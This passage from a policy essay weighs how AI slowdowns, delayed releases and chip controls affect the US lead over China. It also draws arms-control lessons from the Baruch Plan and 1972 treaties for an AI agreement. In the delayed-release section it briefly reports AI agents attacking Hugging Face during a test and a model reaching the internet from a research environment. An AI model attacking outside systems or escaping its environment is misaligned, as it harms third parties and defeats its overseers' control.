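| None | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| A quarter | 11.7 months | 5.8 months | 5.2 months |
| Half | 9.8 months | 4.9 months | 3.3 months |
| Three-quarters | 6.5 months | 3.3 months | 0 |

The last column is probably too pessimistic for large cuts, because a follower has less to copy as it catches up. The essay *America First* argues more generally that if Chinese labs depend on American models for their progress, they may be able to keep up with the leader but not overtake it.

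A one-time cut in computing power would reduce the American lead much less than a freeze would. If a cap held American computing power at its present level while China's grew 3.3-fold a year, the recent rate for the world as a whole, the 16-fold American advantage would be gone in two years and four months. For the United States to stay ahead, a limit on inputs therefore has to rise over time or end.

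It is harder to estimate how much stopping AI from automating research would slow labs down. METR estimates that AI caused 80% of the speed-up at Anthropic, which implies that the company would have moved at about 60% of its actual speed without AI. If every American lab slowed by that much and China kept its present pace, China would close a seven-month lead in about a year and a half. It would take longer if Chinese progress slowed too, as ChinaTalk expects.

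On ChinaTalk's figures, the United States could perhaps take one year of Amodei's "extra year or two" without China's cooperation, but taking two would require either that cooperation or a much larger lead. If American companies took a year longer to reach some dangerous level of ability, Chinese companies working without American help would still arrive a month or two after them. If the Chinese companies lost nothing from the slowdown, they would arrive about five months before the American ones. With a two-year delay, the Chinese companies would arrive first in both cases.

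Aschenbrenner's plan looks tighter still. Today's measured gap would barely cover its six-month stop for safety work.

### Delayed release

In the second scenario, companies develop AI at full speed but test each new model for longer before releasing it to the public. This is close to what Musk suggested. According to ChinaTalk, this approach would preserve the real American lead and might increase it.

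Suppose an American company finishes a model in January and releases it at once, and a Chinese model matches it in August. The company also finishes its next model in January, but holds it until July. When the Chinese labs catch up depends on how much they need a released model to learn from. If they can't progress without one, they catch up the following February. If they don't need one at all, they still catch up in August. Either way, the American company has its model at least seven months before its rivals match it.

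In the second case, however, the best American model on sale would be only one month ahead of its Chinese competitor. The American companies would lose revenue in the meantime, though ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese labs would gain all of it.

Delaying a model's release doesn't prevent harm that the model causes before release. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and the model that reached the internet in September was in a research environment. A longer wait before release would have prevented neither incident. A company could also use its unreleased model to build the next one, so progress might continue at full speed where outsiders can't see it. Delays would protect the public from misuse of a new model and give testers more time, but they wouldn't give safety researchers the extra year that Amodei wants.

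American companies have also begun to restrict copying without delaying releases. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%. If that lasts, Chinese labs will get less from each release, so holding models back would deprive them of less. But Anthropic expects attackers to find ways round the defences. Chinese labs can also train on a coding model's actions, which users can see even when its reasoning is hidden. A slowdown would matter most in coding, because a model that programs well can help build its successor and attack computer systems.

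### Chips, electricity and Chinese research

All of these calculations assume that China's supply of computing power stays close to present trends, but American policy was changing that supply when ChinaTalk published its analysis. After a scandal over the head of Nvidia and an alleged Chinese agent, the US government began requiring data centres abroad to get a licence before renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese clients. According to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*, remote access provides nearly a quarter of China's AI computing power and smuggled chips another fifth.

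If China lost both, it would keep about 56% of its current supply. At 3.25 months per doubling, that would put it almost three months further behind. Tom's Hardware's estimate that the gap could grow to nine months is in the same range. The actual effect should be smaller at first, because the largest Chinese companies have stockpiled chips and middlemen may find computing power in other countries. Smaller labs such as DeepSeek are less protected.

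Electricity is the best reason to doubt that the American advantage will last. China's fast-growing power supply, which Aschenbrenner stressed, could let it run large numbers of less efficient chips, while American companies wait for power lines and argue with local opponents of data centres. For now, however, China is short of chips. Hindustan Times reports that only a fifth of the HBM3 made by one Chinese manufacturer is usable. South Korean companies began shipping this type of AI memory in 2022. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, argues in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that Huawei can't catch up with Nvidia. China's power supply would matter much more in a five-year slowdown than in a 12-month one.

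Export controls may also shorten that period. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) describes a Chinese policy of building a fully self-reliant chip industry and getting more from each chip. The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* quotes an analyst who expects the new restrictions to speed up the switch to Chinese chips. Ord thought the controls might backfire in this way, and that possibility is an argument for using the lead while it exists.

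The other development that could undermine ChinaTalk's conclusion is independent research by Chinese labs. DeepSeek has trained strong models with a fraction of its American rivals' computing power, and scarcity gives Chinese engineers a reason to use less of it. ChinaTalk replies that a lab with more computing power can run more experiments and should find more improvements, and that American companies also adopt whatever Chinese labs publish. This is a reasonable account of the past, but a less secure forecast for a slowdown, in which American labs would run fewer experiments and Chinese labs would have to rely more on their own research.

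ChinaTalk also compares the United States with China as if each were a single developer. The American companies are nearly level, so one that slowed down alone would fall behind its American rivals long before a Chinese lab overtook it. The United States could use its lead to slow down only if the government or the companies themselves could bind all the leading American companies to do so together.

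Such a limit would also benefit the companies that are already ahead. This conflict of interest is real, but it doesn't determine how dangerous the systems are. A government could reduce the conflict by setting the limit itself, applying it to every company above a certain size, and letting evaluators publish enough evidence for outsiders to check. METR's stay at Anthropic didn't meet the last condition because the company withheld so much.

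## When should rivals negotiate if no one knows the schedule?

By the end of 2026 the United States and China had a channel for discussing AI accidents but no agreement on limits. Limits take time to negotiate and longer to verify, so governments that might want them have to decide when to start talks without knowing how soon they will need the limits. Supporters of early talks point out that nobody yet knows who will win, but the main reason to wait is that nobody knows exactly what to limit.

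### Agreeing before anyone knows who gains

In *The Reason of Rules* (1985), Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan argued that people choose fairer rules behind a "veil of uncertainty", when they can't tell how those rules will affect them. Card players can easily agree on rules before the deal, but a player who has seen a good hand will want rules that favour it. John Rawls's better-known veil of ignorance asks people to imagine that they don't know their own place in society. Brennan and Buchanan's negotiators know who they are, but can't predict how a rule will affect their interests over many years.

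Oran Young (1989), in *The politics of international regime formation*, applied the idea to the rules by which states manage shared problems such as pollution. He argued that uncertainty about who will gain makes it easier to find terms that every state considers fair. He also expected talks to go better after a shock, and when states can check compliance. The Chernobyl accident fits his point about shocks. Five months later, in September 1986, states adopted two conventions that created duties to report nuclear accidents and to help one another deal with them, though neither limited reactors.

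An invented example shows how the veil works. Suppose that without an agreement, the country that ends up ahead in AI gains 70 and the other loses 30, after allowing for the danger of a race. With an agreement, each gets 40. A country that gives itself a probability *p* of finishing ahead expects

70*p* − 30(1 − *p*) = 100*p* − 30

without an agreement. At even odds that is 20, so it should sign. It should refuse only if it thinks its chance of finishing ahead is above 70%.

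Rivals also give up less if they agree to limits early. In January 1946 the United States had about seven atomic bombs. By 1959 the American and Soviet arsenals held more than 10,000 warheads, and armed forces had built their plans and budgets around them. Fewer than a quarter of American firms use AI, so most of the economy doesn't depend on it yet.

### Reasons to wait

David Collingridge described the opposite problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was leaded petrol. Oil companies had designed their refineries around it, and car makers their engines.

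An early agreement also has to define what it limits. In 1946 American planners hoped to "denature" reactor fuel by mixing in another isotope, so that countries could use it for electricity but not easily for bombs. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of early attempts to control the atomic bomb, says this idea was highly speculative and has not worked out.

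Negotiators could easily have made a similar mistake with AI. A treaty written in 2023 would probably have limited the computing power used to train a model. That power was then a good guide to the model's ability, but it became a poorer one when reasoning models arrived the next year. More efficient algorithms would have weakened the limit further.

If a country that is behind expects to catch up in three years, it may wait in the hope of better terms rather than sign a treaty that freezes today's positions. The leader may also refuse to sign because it expects its lead to grow. These expectations can't both be right, but either country can prevent an agreement by refusing.

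### When one side is visibly ahead

Suppose both countries in the example agree that one has a 90% chance of finishing ahead. Without an agreement, that country expects 60 and its rival expects −20, so the leader rejects an equal deal worth 40 to each. An unequal deal could still make both better off, for instance by giving the leader 65 and the rival 15. But they would have to bargain over how much the lead is worth, and the rival would have to accept staying behind.

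Disagreement about who is ahead is even worse for a deal. If the benefits of an agreement total 80, the countries can find a division that suits both only if their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to less than 140%. If each gives itself a 75% chance, each wants at least 45, and together they want at least 90, which is more than the agreement provides. The veil therefore helps only if each side is unsure about its own prospects.

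For this reason, the leading American AI companies may find it easier to reach an agreement with one another than the United States and China will. The companies' best public models are nearly equal in capability, so none can be confident of winning, but the American government believes it has a lead over China worth protecting.

### The Baruch Plan

The United States was the visible leader in June 1946, when it offered to put atomic energy under international control. How much it was offering to give up depended on how long its monopoly would last. *How Long Until Armageddon?*, by the historian Michael Gordin, describes estimates that ranged from two years to never. The table combines some of his examples with others from Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* and Steury's *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005).

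| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Implied date of a Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Vannevar Bush and James Conant, government science advisers | September 1944 | 1947 or 1948 |
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | 1951 |
| General Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project | November 1945 | 1960 to 1965, if built in complete secrecy |
| Senator Arthur Vandenberg | December 1945 | 1947 |
| American intelligence | October 1946 | 1950 to 1953 |
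| American intelligence | July 1948 | mid-1953, or mid-1950 at the earliest |
| **First Soviet test** | | **29 August 1949** |

Bush and Conant's estimate was for how long the American and British lead would last, so it isn't exactly comparable with the others.

Gordin finds that people with more access to secrets tended to predict later, less accurate dates for the Soviet bomb. Groves knew that the United States and its allies controlled 97% of the world's known uranium, and he had a low opinion of Soviet industry. The uranium shortage did slow the Soviet project, but Groves hadn't allowed for the hardship Stalin was willing to impose on his country to overcome it. Many forecasters also kept saying "five years" as the years passed. They could do so in good conscience because they rarely specified whether they meant a first test, a stockpile, or a bomb that could reach America.

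Intelligence analysts had better evidence than they used. Steury describes reports in January 1947 that a chemical plant in Soviet-occupied Germany was making 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, when the United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Its only use was in producing uranium metal, and 30 tons a month was enough for up to 60 tons of uranium a month. But prewar geological surveys implied that the Soviet Union didn't have that much ore, and the analysts trusted the surveys. They repeated their forecast of mid-1953 five days before the test and, according to the National Security Archive, again about three weeks after it, when Truman was about to announce that the test had happened.

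#### The terms

The financier Bernard Baruch presented the American offer to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June. His speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), made four main proposals:

- An international authority would own or manage all atomic activities that could endanger world security, and would license and inspect the rest.
- One of its first tasks would be to survey the world's uranium and thorium and take control of them.
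- The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones once the control system was working.
- No country could use its Security Council veto to protect a state that broke the agreement.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy their existing ones within three months. They would consider how to enforce the ban only afterward, and the veto would remain, according to OSTI's *International Control*.

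Baruch's sequence would have required the Soviet Union to reveal its uranium resources while the United States kept its bombs and could still back out. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, the secrecy of its research and of its uranium, and that Washington wanted to see both before deciding whether to continue the game. Gromyko's sequence would have required the United States to disarm before anyone could check what Soviet laboratories were doing.

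#### The refusal

In December 1946 the commission voted ten to none for the American proposals, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* explains that the proposals went no further because the Soviet Union could veto them in the Security Council. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and forty years after the negotiations Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given it up. Carnegie Endowment's *The Quick and the Dead* (2005) similarly argues that Stalin was too close to having his own bomb to accept permanent inferiority.

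Many American officials were also willing to do without a deal. Zaidi and Dafoe write that most looked no more than about a decade ahead, expected to keep the monopoly for many years, and thought they would win any arms race after that. So both governments expected to do well without an agreement, and in the example, that combination of expectations leaves nothing to divide.

A correct forecast might have improved the American offer. Bush and Conant, who expected a short lead, were early supporters of international control, while Groves, who expected a long one, opposed it. If Truman had known in 1946 that the American lead would last only three more years, he would have had more reason to compromise. But Stalin would still have had to admit foreign inspectors, and he saw them as a threat. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that better-informed policymaking probably wouldn't have been enough. They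 warn against drawing strong lessons from a single case, especially since historians know much less about the Soviet side.

### Two treaties of 1972

The Biological Weapons Convention and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, both signed in 1972, came at better moments.

| | Baruch Plan | Biological Weapons Convention | ABM Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stage of the technology** | The United States had a few bombs | Just before genetic engineering | Both sides were building their first systems |
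| **Who was ahead** | The United States, clearly | The United States had already renounced its weapons | Neither side, decisively |
| **How to check compliance** | Inspectors inside each country | No inspection system | Satellites and other remote means |
| **Result** | Never adopted | Still in force, but the Soviet Union secretly broke it for about 20 years | Lasted 30 years, until the United States withdrew in 2002 |

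The Biological Weapons Convention largely avoids the problem of defining a technology too early. It bans biological agents in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification, whatever method produced them, so it already covered genetically engineered agents when they became possible. The same wording makes cheating hard to prove, because a laboratory can often claim a peaceful purpose. Negotiators spent years drafting an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001.

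The ABM Treaty limited large, visible objects. Each side could have two sites, later reduced to one, with up to 100 interceptor missiles per site. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, points out that the arms control talks of this period let both sides monitor compliance with less need for inspectors on the ground. Even so, American officials argued in the 1980s over whether the treaty's definitions allowed tests of space-based defences that used new technologies. When the United States no longer wanted the limits, it could legally leave with six months' notice.

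Neither treaty is a close model for AI. A data centre is as visible as a missile site, but inspectors can't see from outside what its computers are doing. Zaidi and Dafoe also point out that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can reliably retaliate, while there is no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being useful. States may therefore find it harder to accept a permanent limit on AI.

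### Agreements that don't depend on a date

Collingridge recommended choosing policies that are easy to correct if they turn out to be wrong. An AI agreement could do this by linking duties to what systems can do instead of to a year. For example, countries could agree that a company must admit inspectors once its best model's time horizon passes a stated length. If progress is slow, the duty begins later.

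A limit on models' time horizons requires a test that both sides trust and that still works near the limit, but current tests stop giving useful measurements as models improve. The same test error goes unnoticed for longer when progress is slow. If a test shows only half of a model's true horizon, a company passes the limit one doubling time before anyone notices, whether that is four months or seven.

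Duties can begin automatically, but getting inspectors and their equipment ready takes time. Suppose that two governments set a limit at eight times today's horizon, three doublings away, and that a system for verifying it takes 18 months to build.

| | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Models reach the limit | in 12 months | in 21 months |
| Verification, if work starts now | 6 months late | 3 months early |
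| Verification, if work starts in 6 months | 12 months late | 3 months late |

Waiting six months to find out which trend is right would make the system late in both cases. If the two trends are equally likely, starting now leaves an average of 3 months without verification, and starting in six months leaves 7.5.

The governments can't rely on a capability threshold to decide when to start building the system of checks. For the system to be ready in time, work has to begin when the horizon is about a sixth of the limit if the horizon doubles every seven months, but about a twenty-third if it doubles every four. Choosing the right threshold would therefore require a forecast of the pace, which the threshold was meant to make unnecessary. The governments should start building before they agree on the limit, as long as the expense of the system is small compared with the harm of going several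 months without checks.

The governments would still need a plan for the faster trend. One option is to pause development at the limit until the system is ready. The pause would last six months if the horizon doubles every four months, and would be unnecessary if it doubles every seven. Another option is to allow no more than one doubling every six months from the start. Models would then take at least 18 months to reach the limit, but the governments would have to trust each other throughout that period instead of only for the last six months. Either option works better if companies have already practised stopping a training run and proving to outsiders that they have stopped.

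Scheduled renewal lets governments correct terms that turn out badly. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 for 25 years, with reviews every five years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. Five years between reviews is far too long for AI, because at one doubling every four months the time horizon would grow about 33,000-fold, compared with eightfold between yearly reviews. Governments also have to decide what happens if they can't agree. A treaty that expires unless everyone renews it lets whichever country is ahead at the time leave, while one that continues automatically can keep a bad definition in force.

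Avoiding dates is not enough to make an agreement acceptable. The Baruch Plan had no timetable, since each stage was to begin only after the previous one had succeeded. It failed partly because the two sides couldn't agree on who should give something up first.

### Plan A and its critics

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040* (also known as "Plan A"), a detailed plan for an agreement. It is a recommendation in the form of a story in which superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments act together to delay it until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the researchers don't think people can prevent superintelligence, only slow it down until the world is ready.

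Under the plan, the two countries agree to regulate AI jointly and ban runaway self-improvement, with checks on whether each complies. Buteau writes in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* that the plan assumes the most dangerous work needs large data centres and scarce chips, which inspectors can find. The plan also makes research transparent and lets many companies and countries nearly catch up to the frontier. This should help keep the agreement stable, because no country would be far enough ahead to gain much by leaving.

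Even with the delay, change would not feel slow to most people. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) says that under the plan, only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s.

Some critics reject the reason for having any plan. Semafor reports that supporters of faster AI development dismiss the idea that superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity. Kokotajlo replied that the AI Futures Project wants the growth AI could bring, but that people have to avoid the risks to benefit from it.

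A more specific criticism is that the deal would be most fragile at the beginning. *Introducing Plan A*, an essay by Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the plan's text, explains that the United States seeks the deal in the late 2020s, after several alarming advances convince the country that it is losing control. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on the forum LessWrong, says that events may well frighten governments into something similar, but that AI tools for enforcing the deal will still be weak when it has to start and will improve only later.

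In November, the AI Futures Project forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive in 2027 if nobody slowed development much, which makes the plan's schedule look even tighter. If the forecast is right, a government that waits until the late 2020s may have very little time left to negotiate.

The agreement would also have to last a long time. In the earlier example of inspections based on data centres, better algorithms let a country hide a dangerous project after a little over six years. An agreement that began in 2028 would face that problem in 2034, six years before the plan allows superintelligence. It would need to tighten its limits on hardware over time or strictly control research into better algorithms.

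In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) propose stopping dangerous AI research until developers can build superintelligence safely. They set no target year and include the full text of a sample treaty. In the November 2025 version, they accept that under the agreement the United States would give up its lead, inspections could leak sensitive information, and industry and financial markets would bear costs. They consider these drawbacks smaller than the danger of a race.

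They also believe their agreement would work if governments adopted it today, but that advances in AI could make it less effective and that the political will for it doesn't exist yet. If Young was right about shocks, that will is most likely to appear suddenly after an accident, when negotiators have little time to write a treaty. American experts drafted the basis of the Baruch Plan in about two months in early 1946, and they relied partly on the idea of denaturing. Governments that aren't ready to sign an AI agreement can still pay engineers to test its technical assumptions now.
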